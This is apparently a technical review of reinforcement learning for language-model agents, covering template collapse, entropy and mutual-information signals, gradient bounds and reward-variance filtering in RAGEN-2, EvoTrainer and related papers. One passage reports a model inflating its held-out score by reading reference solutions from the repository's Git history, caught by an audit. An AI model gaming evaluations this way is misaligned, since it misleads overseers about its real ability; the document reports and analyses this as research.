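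Wang and colleagues slightly overstate their own data when they describe template collapse as invisible to entropy. In the unfiltered run they plot, entropy spiked while input dependence fell. Someone who took high entropy as a sign of healthy exploration would have read the spike as an improvement.

Practical advice tends to warn of falling entropy instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on language models, lists several warning signs: entropy per token sliding from about 0.4 towards 0.05, reward deviation falling to zero, spikes in KL and gradient norm, and a growing share of unparseable outputs. According to the guide, most failed runs show such signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The 50-step leads in *RAGEN* fit that range, but Sokoban is an exception.

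*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer. Across the paper's models and datasets, entropy rose sharply as the reward began to collapse. The rise seems to have contributed to the collapse. Suppressing the tokens with the largest predicted increase in entropy made training more stable, and suppressing those with the largest predicted decrease brought collapse sooner.

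*RAGEN* includes a drop in entropy in its summary of the echo trap, but entropy also declined steadily in a healthy GRPO run on FrozenLake, and it rose quickly or moved erratically in the GRPO runs that collapsed. These findings need not conflict. Entropy falls in low-entropy collapse, can stay high in template collapse, and would rise in a policy that is breaking down into incoherent text, so one cannot say which direction is bad without knowing which failure is under way.

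Training systems usually generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. This discrepancy is another candidate for the earliest warning. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that it often behaved abnormally before entropy or gradient norm did. However, it is a sign of unstable optimisation, and an agent could presumably drift into templates while the optimisation stayed numerically stable.

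### Shorter reasoning and longer attempts

Reasoning usually gets shorter as agents train. In *RAGEN*, the average length of a Sokoban reasoning block fell from 307 tokens to 105 after 100 steps and 90 after 200. In the bandit task, it fell from 66 tokens to 18. *RAGEN-2* reports declines in all eight of the training runs it plots, including runs on robot manipulation, navigation and spatial puzzles. Wang and colleagues treat this shortening as a behavioural signature of template collapse.

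Reasoning does get shorter during training, but this is weak evidence of collapse. Two of the eight runs are on Sokoban, one with filtering and one without, and reasoning got shorter in both, even though filtering is supposed to preserve input dependence. Agents may also drop text they don't need. When Wang and colleagues trained an agent on Sokoban without any reasoning, it solved 20.7% of puzzles, against 21.5% for the agent that reasoned. In a version of Sokoban with unfamiliar symbols, the agent without reasoning did better, at 26.2% against 18.8%. Reasoning stayed longer, at 31 tokens after 200 steps, on a bandit task whose payoffs contradicted what the arms' names suggested, which fits the idea that reasoning length depends partly on how much reasoning the task requires.

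A rise in unparseable outputs is a reason to look closer, but valid formatting is only weak evidence against collapse, because templated reasoning can still be correctly formatted.

In *EvoTrainer*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that attempts grew longer in one run while the success rate was still improving. EvoTrainer is a system in which a language model inspects finished training runs and proposes what to try next. In one branch, a four-billion-parameter model was learning to repair software by searching files, editing code and running tests, and hidden tests checked the result. Its success rate on 77 held-out tasks rose from 29.71% at step 75 to 33.28% at step 125. Over the same 50 steps, the average attempt grew from 36 or 37 turns to 76.3.

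The held-out success rate gave no warning in this case, but the training reward did, and other measurements also worsened. The average reward, which included more than the hidden tests, fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Between the start of training and step 125, the share of attempts that ran past 70 turns rose from 7.8% to 60.7%, and the number caught by a filter for degenerate attempts rose from 23 to 194.

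It is debatable how bad the branch was. The filter catches attempts that last at most three turns without an edit, attempts that neither edit nor earn any correctness reward, and attempts that pass 60 turns without earning any correctness reward. Chen and colleagues call the last kind an echo trap, using the term for long failures rather than shrinking reward variance. Once the average attempt lasts 76 turns, most failures will pass the 60-turn mark, so the count of degenerate attempts will rise almost automatically with length. The gain in success was small, about 22 attempts out of 616, and came from a single random seed. Chen and colleagues rejected the branch and kept another that scored 31.49%. They may have been right, since attempts twice as long take far more compute, but they do not show that the rejected branch later failed.

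The collapse was much clearer when they tried to discourage long rollouts. They multiplied the correctness reward by a factor that fell from 1.0 towards 0.7 as a rollout used up its turns. In a branch with a graded correctness reward, the average rollout shrank from 36.5 turns to 6.2 within 50 steps, and to a single turn by step 175. Success fell from 24.7% to 19.2% and then to zero, while the correctness reward rose from 0.834 to 0.910. An agent can hardly repair software in one turn, so the graded reward evidently came from something else, perhaps from tests that already passed before the agent touched the code.

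Chen and colleagues also ran a control branch without the multiplier. It still averaged 39 turns and 26.5% success at step 350. Turn count distinguished the failing branch from the healthy one by step 50. The share of groups with no useful reward differences would not have distinguished them early on, since it was 39.0% in the failing branch at step 100 and 42.9% in the healthy one at step 200.

Even a success rate on held-out tasks can mislead. A nine-billion-parameter model in the same project scored 48.80% because it could look up reference solutions in the repository's Git history. An audit found unusual Git commands and a late jump in response length. After Chen and colleagues removed the history, the score fell to 31.04%.

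### What a correlation of 0.39 can justify

The main evidence for tracking mutual information alongside these curves comes from a comparison across runs. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and the filtering, then ranked the runs by each measurement and by success. The best version of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

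A correlation of 0.39 is modest, since the ranking by mutual information accounts for about 15% (0.39²) of the variation in the ranking by success. If the two quantities are roughly jointly normal, the run with more mutual information is also the more successful one in about 63% of randomly chosen pairs. Picking the run with lower entropy would be right about 55% of the time, and picking at random 50%. Mutual information predicts success better than entropy here, but not well enough to be the only basis for choosing between two runs.

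The figure is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of runs behind it, and a correlation of this size would need about 26 independent runs to be significant at the usual 5% level. It is the highest value among several versions of the measure, and choosing the highest tends to overstate the correlation. Filtering improved both mutual information and success, so some of the correlation may reflect the difference between heavily and lightly filtered runs.

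Results elsewhere in *RAGEN-2* show how loose the relationship can be. Twelve different Sokoban configurations come with a retrieval accuracy, taken at the step where success peaked, and a note of whether the success rate ever fell below 1%. Four of them are enough to show the problem:

| Prompts used for training | Retrieval accuracy | Peak success | Fell below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 0.54 | 17% | Yes |
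| Highest reward variance, 90% of the total variance | 0.84 | 38% | No |
| Selected by response length | 0.91 | 16% | Yes |
| Reward variance at least 20% of the batch maximum | 0.36 | 45% | No |

The second row fits the theory. The last two contradict it, because the run with the highest retrieval accuracy of the twelve had the lowest success, and the run with the lowest accuracy had the highest. The rank correlation between retrieval accuracy and success is about −0.16 over all twelve configurations, and about +0.46 without those two. Twelve runs are too few to settle whether retrieval accuracy tracks success. Entropy does no better, with a correlation of about −0.04.

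Retrieval accuracy in the length-filtered run was 0.91 when success peaked, and it may have dropped afterwards, in time to warn of the collapse. That run shows only that reasoning can be specific and still poor. The run with an accuracy of 0.36 is stronger evidence against using retrieval accuracy as an alarm, because an alarm set to go off below 0.5, for example, would have interrupted the most successful of the twelve configurations.

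Another contrary result comes from a run that used every prompt but kept only the best and worst attempts at each, half of the total. With this filtering, the mutual-information proxy fell from 0.83 to 0.20 while success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%. The rise may be noise, since the unfiltered setup peaks anywhere from 12.9% to 17% in different parts of the paper. The proxy's scale is also unclear, because a third run in the same comparison has a value of 1.80, which is impossible for retrieval accuracy. Still, the drop in the proxy brought no visible loss of success.

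Comparing finished runs cannot show whether a fall in mutual information during a run predicts a later fall in success, which is what an operator wants to know. The *RAGEN-2* curves in which input dependence drops first are better evidence than the correlation across finished runs, but they come from a few runs that the same researchers chose to plot. A proper test would fix the alarm threshold and the definition of collapse in advance, apply them to new runs, and count both the collapses caught in time and the healthy runs interrupted. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* offers a usable definition: the reward falls below half its current value within the next 50 gradient steps and stays there for at least ten.

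Other groups have so far produced more evidence of the failure itself than of whether mutual information can detect it. Before either *RAGEN* paper appeared, Wei and colleagues saw agents built on another kind of model repeat themselves across different inputs. Chen and colleagues tested the filtering method from *RAGEN-2* on mathematics, programming and software repair, but did not test its mutual-information measure.

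On this evidence, mutual information is worth plotting, and a sustained fall is a good reason to read what the agent is writing. The evidence does not support stopping a run automatically when mutual information drops, or trusting a run because it stays high. Wang and colleagues do not use mutual information in their own early-stopping rule, which ends a run when reward variance stays below 10% of its initial average for five iterations in a row, or when validation success stays below 1% for five checkpoints.

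## Why updates continue when rewards no longer tell attempts apart

When every attempt at a prompt earns about the same reward, the reward gives training little reason to favour one attempt over another. The parameters usually keep moving anyway. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues argue that these updates cause template collapse. Their argument has four steps:

1. If rewards for a prompt hardly vary, the task gradient from that prompt is small.
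2. The regularisation gradient keeps its size, so it makes up more of the update.
3. The regularisation gradient takes no account of the input.
4. Many such updates therefore make the agent's reasoning depend less on its input.

The claim about the task gradient has a short proof, and the claim about the size of the regularisation gradient holds with some qualifications. The claims about the input are much less well supported, and some of Wang and colleagues' own results count against them.

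### Why similar rewards mean a small task gradient

Fix a prompt $x$ and let $s(z)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ be the score function, the direction in parameter space that makes rollout $z$ more probable. Let $A$ be the rollout's advantage over the expected reward for the prompt. The expected task gradient is then $g_{\text{task}}=\mathbb E[A\,s]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root-mean-squares. For any direction $u$ of length 1,

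$$|\langle u,g_{\text{task}}\rangle|=|\mathbb E[A\langle u,s\rangle]|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E[A^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E[\langle u,s\rangle^2]}\le\sqrt{\mathbb E[A^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\|s\|^2}.$$

This holds for every direction, including that of the gradient itself. The average squared advantage is just the reward variance, written $\mathrm{RV}(x)$, so

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{RV}(x)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\|s\|^2}.$$

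If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its standard deviation is 0.5 on a puzzle that the agent solves half the time and about 0.1 on one that it solves once in a hundred attempts. If the score term is the same for both, the upper bound on the gradient is one-fifth as large for the harder puzzle.

The inequality works in one direction only, so large reward variance does not guarantee a large gradient. If a coin flip decides the reward, the variance is large, but every behaviour earns the same on average, so the expected gradient is zero.

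Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had already proved a similar result for single answers with rewards between −1 and 1:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\le 6L\gamma\cdot\mathrm{Std}(R\mid x)^{2/3}.$$

Here $V(x)$ is the expected reward, $L$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the largest effect a small parameter change can have on the network's raw outputs. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives a tighter bound. Each token's contribution to the score averages to zero given the tokens before it, and its mean square is at most $\gamma^2$. The mean square of the whole score is therefore at most $L\gamma^2$, so the bound is $\sqrt L\,\gamma\cdot\mathrm{Std}(R\mid x)$.

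Razin and colleagues also extended their theorem to PPO and tested whether it matters in practice on seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many inputs had almost no reward variation even though their average reward was poor. Reinforcement learning barely improved on those inputs, and it did worse relative to supervised training on the datasets where they were common. Changing the sampling temperature, raising the learning rate or adding an entropy bonus was not enough to fix this. A short supervised phase worked much better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

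Razin and colleagues observed that their models failed to improve on certain inputs, as one would expect if the gradient there was close to zero. A small task gradient can explain why an agent stops learning, but if the agent gets worse, something else must be the cause.

### The size of what remains

*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the rewards in a GRPO group are equal, only the regularisation gradient remains. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while this happens.

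*CIGPO* (2026) reports an extreme case. An agent was learning to answer questions by reading evidence over several turns, and any output in the wrong format scored −2. At step 200 the average reward was −2.000, every group had zero advantage, and the policy-gradient loss was 0.000. The outputs were garbled and had very high entropy. Equal rewards explain why the agent could not recover, but its formatting must have broken down earlier, while rewards still varied.

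The regularisation gradient contains no reward, so reward variance has no direct effect on it. It has limits of its own, however. The gradient of the KL penalty is

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb E\left[s\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x)}\right].$$

The gradient of the KL penalty has the same form as the task gradient, with the log-ratio in place of the advantage. The same proof shows that its size cannot exceed the product of the log-ratio's standard deviation and the score term. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the log-ratio and the gradient are both zero. The gradient can grow only as the policy moves away from the reference model. The entropy bonus's gradient has a similar upper bound, set by how much the log-probabilities of the agent's rollouts vary.

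A rough calculation suggests how similar rewards must be before regularisation outweighs the task signal. Suppose that the log-probability of a rollout typically varies by 10 nats (units of natural logarithm) around its average. With the entropy coefficient of 0.001 from *RAGEN-2*, the upper bounds on the entropy and task gradients are equal when the standard deviation of reward is 0.01. In Sokoban each extra move reduces the reward by 0.1, so the rewards in a group of failed attempts vary by more than that unless nearly all the attempts use the same number of moves. The actual gradients could compare differently from their upper bounds, but with a coefficient this small, the entropy bonus probably dominates only where rewards are almost identical.

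Some PPO recipes subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) extends the theorem of Razin and colleagues to this objective, where the relevant quantity is the variance of the reward after the penalty. Eight attempts with the same task reward can therefore still have different advantages if some have drifted further from the reference model than others.

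To measure the two gradients, Wang and colleagues sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The norm of the task gradient rose with reward variance, while the norm of the regularisation gradient stayed flat. This supports their claims about the gradients' sizes. But they say in one place that the task gradient nearly vanishes for the lowest-variance prompts, and in another that it remains substantial but carries almost no useful signal.

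The theorem limits the expected gradient, but the gradient computed from 16 rollouts also includes sampling noise, so it can be substantial without violating the theorem. In PPO, a critic that predicts the wrong score can produce nonzero advantages even when all the rewards are equal. If those errors are large, much of the movement on low-variance prompts comes from noise in the task gradient rather than from regularisation.

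### How far noise can carry the parameters

Suppose that the updates contain no useful signal at all. At each step the parameters move by $\eta\,\xi_t$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the noise vectors $\xi_t$ are independent, average to zero and have mean squared length $v$. After $T$ steps the displacement is $\eta\sum_t\xi_t$. Squaring it produces one term for each step and a cross term for each pair of steps. The cross terms average to zero because the steps are independent, which leaves

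$$\mathbb E\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2=\eta^2\,T\,v.$$

The typical distance therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps. A full *RAGEN-2* run has about 1,600 updates (400 iterations with four updates each). Over that many steps, pure noise moves the parameters about 40 step lengths from where they started, while steps in a constant direction would move them 1,600. So a weak force that always points the same way can move the parameters farther than much larger noise.

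Wang and colleagues use this result to illustrate why updates without signal do harm. It shows that the parameters drift, but not that the drift leads to templates. Random changes to a trained network could damage its grammar or formatting as easily as its attention to the grid, yet agents in template collapse still write fluent text.

The optimiser affects the size of these steps. Adam, the usual choice, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If every gradient becomes ten times smaller and stays that way, both quantities eventually shrink tenfold and the steps return to their old size. Adam can therefore turn a tiny regularisation gradient, or tiny noise, into steps of ordinary size.

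Adam restores the size of the steps only when nearly the whole batch has low reward variance, and it does so slowly. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so, as Razin and colleagues point out, a low-variance prompt still contributes little when it shares a batch with prompts whose rewards vary. With the settings in *RAGEN-2*, Adam's estimate of gradient size averages over roughly the last thousand updates. If all gradients suddenly fell tenfold, the steps would still be only about a fifth of their old length after 1,600 updates. Adam compensates fully only when gradients have been small from the start or when the run is much longer.

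### Whether regularisation ignores the input

Wang and colleagues describe the regularisation gradient as input-agnostic, citing its equal norm across groups of prompts. Equal norms don't establish this, because gradients with the same norm can point in opposite directions.

An agent might have two inputs and two stock phrases, A and B. The reference model uses A 90% of the time for the first input and B 90% of the time for the second, but training has made the agent use each phrase half the time for both inputs. The KL penalty then pushes the agent towards A on the first input and towards B on the second. The two gradients have the same norm, and both restore the agent's dependence on its input. Showing that regularisation treats inputs alike would require comparing the directions of the gradients for different prompts, which a chart of norms does not include.

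The KL penalty depends on the input but not on the reward, since it compares the policy with what the reference model would write for that same input. Wang and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon$ for every input, the agent's mutual information differs from the reference model's by at most an amount that goes to zero with $\varepsilon$.

The theorem's numerical bound is very loose, as the paper acknowledges. With traces of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 and a divergence of only 0.01 nats, it allows input dependence to differ from the reference model's by more than 240 bits, while an estimate from a batch of eight prompts cannot exceed 3 bits. But the theorem does show that a strong KL penalty holds input dependence near the reference model's level rather than eroding it.

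Their experiments are consistent with this, since input dependence held steady in the runs with KL or entropy regularisation. Varying the strength of each term changed entropy much more than it changed mutual information. If regularisation were erasing the differences between inputs, stronger regularisation should have erased them faster.

The account fits the entropy bonus better. The bonus pushes the agent's output on every input towards the same uniform distribution over all possible text, which contains no information about the input. Wang and colleagues found that pushing entropy too high led to instability and collapse. But uniformly random text is gibberish, so something else, perhaps the KL penalty or the reward, would have to keep the templates readable.

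The task gradient could also produce templates without any regularisation. A stock phrase that happens to precede a success on one puzzle becomes more probable, and because the same parameters handle every puzzle, it may become more probable on the others too. The first RAGEN project explained the echo trap in much the same way.

### A signal-to-noise bound that cannot detect noise

Wang and colleagues describe their theory in terms of a signal-to-noise ratio, and they prove a bound on it. Suppose that a rollout's reward is $\mu(z)+\varepsilon$, where $\mu(z)$ is the average reward for that rollout and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the expected task gradient divided by the root-mean-square error of its estimate from $G$ rollouts. Their bound is

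$$\mathrm{SNR}(x)\le\sqrt G\,\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{RV}(x)}}{\sigma(x)}.$$

$\mathrm{RV}$ is the total variance, so it includes the noise. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\mu(z)$ among rollouts, then $\mathrm{RV}=\tau^2+\sigma^2$, and the right-hand side of the bound equals $\sqrt G\,\sqrt{1+\tau^2/\sigma^2}$, which is never less than $\sqrt G$. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the upper bound on the ratio is therefore at least 4, even if the rewards are pure noise and the true ratio is zero.

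The repair is short. The noise averages to zero whatever the agent did, so $\mathbb E[\varepsilon s]=0$, and only $\mu$ contributes to the expected gradient. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to $\mu$ alone gives $\|g_{\text{task}}\|\le\tau\sqrt{\mathbb E\|s\|^2}$. The error of the estimate is at least $\sigma\sqrt{\mathbb E\|s\|^2/G}$, as in the original proof. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\mathrm{SNR}(x)\le\sqrt G\,\frac{\tau(x)}{\sigma(x)}.$$

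The repaired bound does go to zero as the signal disappears. With 16 rollouts and a total variance of 1, 99% of it noise, the original ceiling is 4.02 and the repaired one is 0.40. The repaired bound supports the general idea, but it also shows that total reward variance is a poor guide when luck affects the outcome.

In Sokoban, the same moves on the same grid always earn the same reward, so $\sigma=0$ and neither bound is informative. The task gradient is still noisy because each group contains only a few rollouts. But shrinking every reward difference tenfold would shrink the expected gradient and its sampling error by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. In a deterministic puzzle, smaller reward differences therefore weaken the task gradient only relative to something else, such as the regularisation gradient or the critic's errors.

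### Training on high-variance and low-variance prompts

To test whether reward variance drives learning, Wang and colleagues trained four agents on Sokoban. At every step they ranked the eight prompts by reward variance, and each agent learned from only one quarter of the ranking:

| Prompts used | Reported variance | Success | Input-dependence measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
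| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The agents that learned from the upper half of the ranking did nearly twice as well as the others. The main pattern is a single large drop in success between prompts with substantial variance and prompts with almost none. Wang and colleagues write that success falls monotonically, but the lowest quarter did slightly better than the third.

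They call this direct causal evidence. It is good evidence that the choice of prompts matters, but variance was not the only thing that changed. In Sokoban, a group with almost no variance usually consists of failures, or of successes that all took about the same number of moves. Compared with agents trained on mixed groups, agents trained on these groups see different puzzles and get less information from them. The result would look much the same if low-variance prompts taught the agent nothing and regularisation did no harm.

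The input-dependence measure falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.73, which does suggest some kind of erosion, but the fall is modest. If the measure is retrieval accuracy, as it is in the paper's other Sokoban ablations, chance would be 0.125, so the agent with the weakest task gradient was still far from template collapse. Repeating the lowest-variance run with the KL and entropy coefficients set to zero would test the proposed mechanism directly. If regularisation causes the fall, the measure should not fall in that run.

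A related comparison is harder to reconcile with the theory. An agent trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance reached 44% success, and one trained on the half with the lowest variance reached 29%, as the theory predicts. But an agent trained on all the prompts peaked at only 17% and later fell below 1%, which never happened to the agent trained on the low-variance half. If updates on low-variance prompts cause collapse, the agent trained only on those prompts should have done worst.

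Entropy reached 5.31 in the low-variance run, compared with 2.76 in the run on all prompts and 1.47 in the run on the high-variance half. This fits an entropy bonus acting with little opposition. However, the quartile runs show no such rise, and each condition seems to have been run only once.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues made FrozenLake increasingly random. As randomness rose, success and mutual information fell and conditional entropy rose. Training on high-variance prompts clearly helped up to 50% randomness, but the advantage disappeared at 80–100%. This is expected from the repaired bound, since reward variance in a very random world mostly measures luck. The fall in mutual information is less informative. When moves seldom have their intended effect, reasoning about the particular grid stops helping, so almost any theory of learning would predict that the agent does less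 of it.

### Filtering prompts by reward variance

The practical remedy in *RAGEN-2* is to discard low-variance prompts before each update. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample $G$ rollouts for each of the $P$ prompts.
2. Compute the variance of the rewards for each prompt.
3. Rank the prompts from highest variance to lowest.
4. Keep prompts from the top of the ranking until they account for a fraction $\rho$ of the total variance, and update on those alone.

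Suppose eight prompts have variances of 5, 4, 3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, which add up to 12.4. With $\rho=0.9$, the kept prompts must account for at least 11.16. The first three add up to 12, so the update uses only those three. In one Sokoban comparison, the filter kept an average of 3.2 out of 8 prompts. The share it keeps varies with the batch, whereas the filter in the first RAGEN project kept a fixed share, by default the top quarter.

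Wang and colleagues tested the filter with several algorithms and models. Each cell in the table below gives the peak success rate in per cent, first without the filter, then with it. MetaMathQA consists of mathematics questions with repeated attempts, and Countdown requires an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that omits standard-deviation normalisation.

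| Algorithm and model size | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 3 billion | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| GRPO, 3 billion | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, 3 billion | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |
| PPO, 0.5 billion | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 10.0 → 9.8 | 23.0 → 22.3 |
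| PPO, 7 billion | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |

Success rose in 30 of the 40 comparisons, stayed the same in 2 and fell in 8. Many of the changes are too small to interpret. With 512 validation prompts, chance alone can easily shift the difference between two success rates by two points, and comparing peaks adds noise. The large gains are mostly on Sokoban, where success was higher with the filter in ten of the eleven comparisons. The largest are on FrozenLake with a vision-language model, where success rose from 16.0% to 69.5% with text input and from 19.5% to 79.0% with images.

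The Sokoban gain from filtering prompts by reward variance recurs elsewhere in the paper, although its size varies. For the three-billion-parameter model with 8 prompts and 16 rollouts each, peak success is between 23.6% and 38% with the filter and never exceeds 17% without it. Filters based on total reward, entropy, variation in entropy and response length worked less well. They reached peaks of 16% to 24%, and every one of those runs later fell below 1% success.

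In one comparison, simply using more puzzles worked as well as filtering. With the total held at 128 rollouts per iteration, an agent that attempted 128 different puzzles once each without the filter reached 23.6% success, the same as an agent that attempted 8 puzzles 16 times each with it. Some of the filter's benefit may come from making up for a narrow choice of puzzles. The filter also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%, because fewer rollouts go through the update.

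### Why the filter might help

A GRPO group with no reward variance already contributes nothing to the task gradient, including noise. Filtering out such a group therefore removes only its regularisation gradient and raises the weight of the remaining groups.

Wang and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the filtered gradient is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sigma_i^2$, where $S$ is the set of $n$ groups that the filter keeps and $\sigma_i^2$ is now the noise variance of group $i$'s gradient. They conclude that dropping groups with low reward variance lowers the error, which would follow if those groups had especially noisy gradients. With ordinary advantages, however, their gradients are usually less noisy than those of other groups, because noise in the reward is part of the reward's variance.

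Suppose that only three of eight groups contribute any signal or noise, and that those three are equally noisy. Dropping the other five raises the mean squared error about sevenfold, from 3/64 to 3/9 of one group's noise variance, and raises the squared length of the signal by the same factor. The filtered gradient is just a longer version of the unfiltered one, and Adam would largely undo the difference in length.

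The benefit must therefore come from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues propose that the filter works by removing regularisation on prompts that have no opposing signal. With PPO, the filter may remove updates caused by critic errors. With GRPO, it may remove groups in which std normalisation turns tiny reward differences into large advantages. In the table, the filter improved GRPO on Sokoban by 9.0 points but did not help Dr. GRPO, which weakly suggests this last effect. One pair of results is not enough to confirm it, and no experiment in *RAGEN-2* separates the three explanations.

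Wang and colleagues suggest a quick test of whether filtering will help. Sample one batch, compute the reward variance for each prompt, and divide the standard deviation of those values by their mean:

| Setting | Std/Mean | Change in success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 14 billion parameters | 1.29 | +4.6 points |
| Sokoban, 3 billion parameters | 1.16 | +3.2 points |
| FrozenLake, 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.33 | −5.0 points |

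A high ratio means that some prompts have much more variance than others, so the filter can separate them. In the FrozenLake batch, even the least varied prompt had nearly a third of the variance of the most varied one, and filtering discarded usable data. The idea is sensible, but three settings are too few to establish a threshold.

The reported "variance" looks like a standard deviation, which matters to anyone who copies the test because the ratio depends on which of the two is used. The largest value reported for Sokoban with groups of eight is 6.00. A success scores about 11.6 points more than a failure, so even a single success among eight attempts would give a variance of about 17. Four successes in eight would give a standard deviation of about 6.2, which is much closer to the reported value.

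### Refilling the batch instead of shrinking it

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, handles uninformative groups with dynamic sampling. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), it identifies groups with zero reward variance and resamples them, so that every group in the update has an informative gradient. *What Broke & Why* reports that DAPO beat an earlier reasoning model on a mathematics competition in half the training steps, and that a plain GRPO baseline in the same work scored far lower and collapsed.

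Wang and colleagues treat DAPO's selection as a special case of their filter with $\rho$ close to 1. Their filter leaves a smaller batch, so each step takes less compute, while DAPO's dynamic sampling keeps the batch full by generating extra rollouts. If half of all groups have zero variance, filling the batch takes about twice as many rollouts, and for an agent each rollout is a complete episode.

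The two methods also treat groups with a little variance differently. Suppose all 16 attempts at a Sokoban puzzle fail, but some use five moves and others ten. The move penalty gives them different rewards, so dynamic sampling keeps the group, although it can only teach the agent to fail in fewer moves. A filter that ranks prompts by variance will probably drop the group if any attempt at another puzzle in the batch succeeded.

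This may be why adding the filter to DAPO still helped on Sokoban, raising its result from 16.2% to 21.3%. GRPO with the filter reached 21.1%, so DAPO's other features made almost no difference once the filter was in place.

### Collapse without a KL penalty

If regularisation is the main cause of collapse, removing it should prevent collapse. The evidence is mixed. In the first RAGEN project, Wang and colleagues found that dropping the KL penalty raised success and extended the stable phase of training, which supports the theory. But they kept a small entropy bonus and did not measure input dependence.

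By contrast, *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that removing the KL penalty from GRPO did not stop a multi-turn agent from collapsing, so collapse does not require a KL penalty. The paper attributes the collapse to noisy advantage estimates, which get worse over many turns when the environment is partly hidden or keeps changing.

Small experiments on drone control show how the KL penalty can interact with other parts of a training recipe. In *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence*, Filatov, Fedorov and Filatova (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to write velocity commands for a simulated quadrotor. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, the entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.03 within 60 steps and the standard deviation of reward fell from 0.15 to 0.07. The agent ended up commanding zero velocity in every situation, and its success rate was 0%.

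Without the KL penalty, entropy stayed between 0.20 and 0.30, but the agent still did not learn. Keeping the KL penalty but removing the penalty for jerky movement had almost the same effect. So collapse seems to have required both the pull towards the original model and a reward that favoured staying still. The runs without collapse lasted only 64 steps and might have collapsed later, but the run that collapsed, which lasted 252 steps, had already lost nearly all its entropy by step 64.

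The agent did learn when Filatov and colleagues replaced the numerical commands with five labels, each of which selected settings for a conventional controller. It reached 98.6% success after 64 steps and 100% after 256, with the KL penalty still in place. This does not show that the agent had begun to respond to its situation, because the conventional controller also reached 100% without the agent when its settings were fixed to those of one label. An agent that always chose that label would therefore have reached 100% too.

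Other explanations of collapse point to the task gradient. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes collapse in agents that use search tools to "lazy likelihood displacement", in which training fails to raise the probability of correct responses, or lowers it along with that of incorrect ones. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also studies search agents and finds that negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. When an attempt fails, GRPO penalises its correct steps along with its mistakes. In the paper's runs, entropy rose and then collapsed as the agent's language degraded.

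In these accounts, rewards still differ between attempts, and the resulting updates cause the harm. A filter that keeps high-variance prompts may not help, because a group with one success and fifteen failures passes it easily, and the update still penalises every correct step in the failed attempts.

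## Why many turns weaken the learning signal

Longer episodes weaken the learning signal in two ways. More turns give the agent more chances to fail, so on hard tasks fewer groups contain both successes and failures. When a group does contain both, each rollout's single reward applies to all of its turns, though few of them may have affected the result.

### How often a group carries a signal

Suppose a task requires a series of correct decisions, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes a task with 5 decisions about 59% of the time, but one with 28 decisions only about 5% of the time.

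With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a GRPO group produces a task gradient only if its outcomes are mixed. If each of $n$ rollouts succeeds independently with probability $p$, they all succeed with probability $p^n$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

$$P_{\text{sig}}(p,n)=1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

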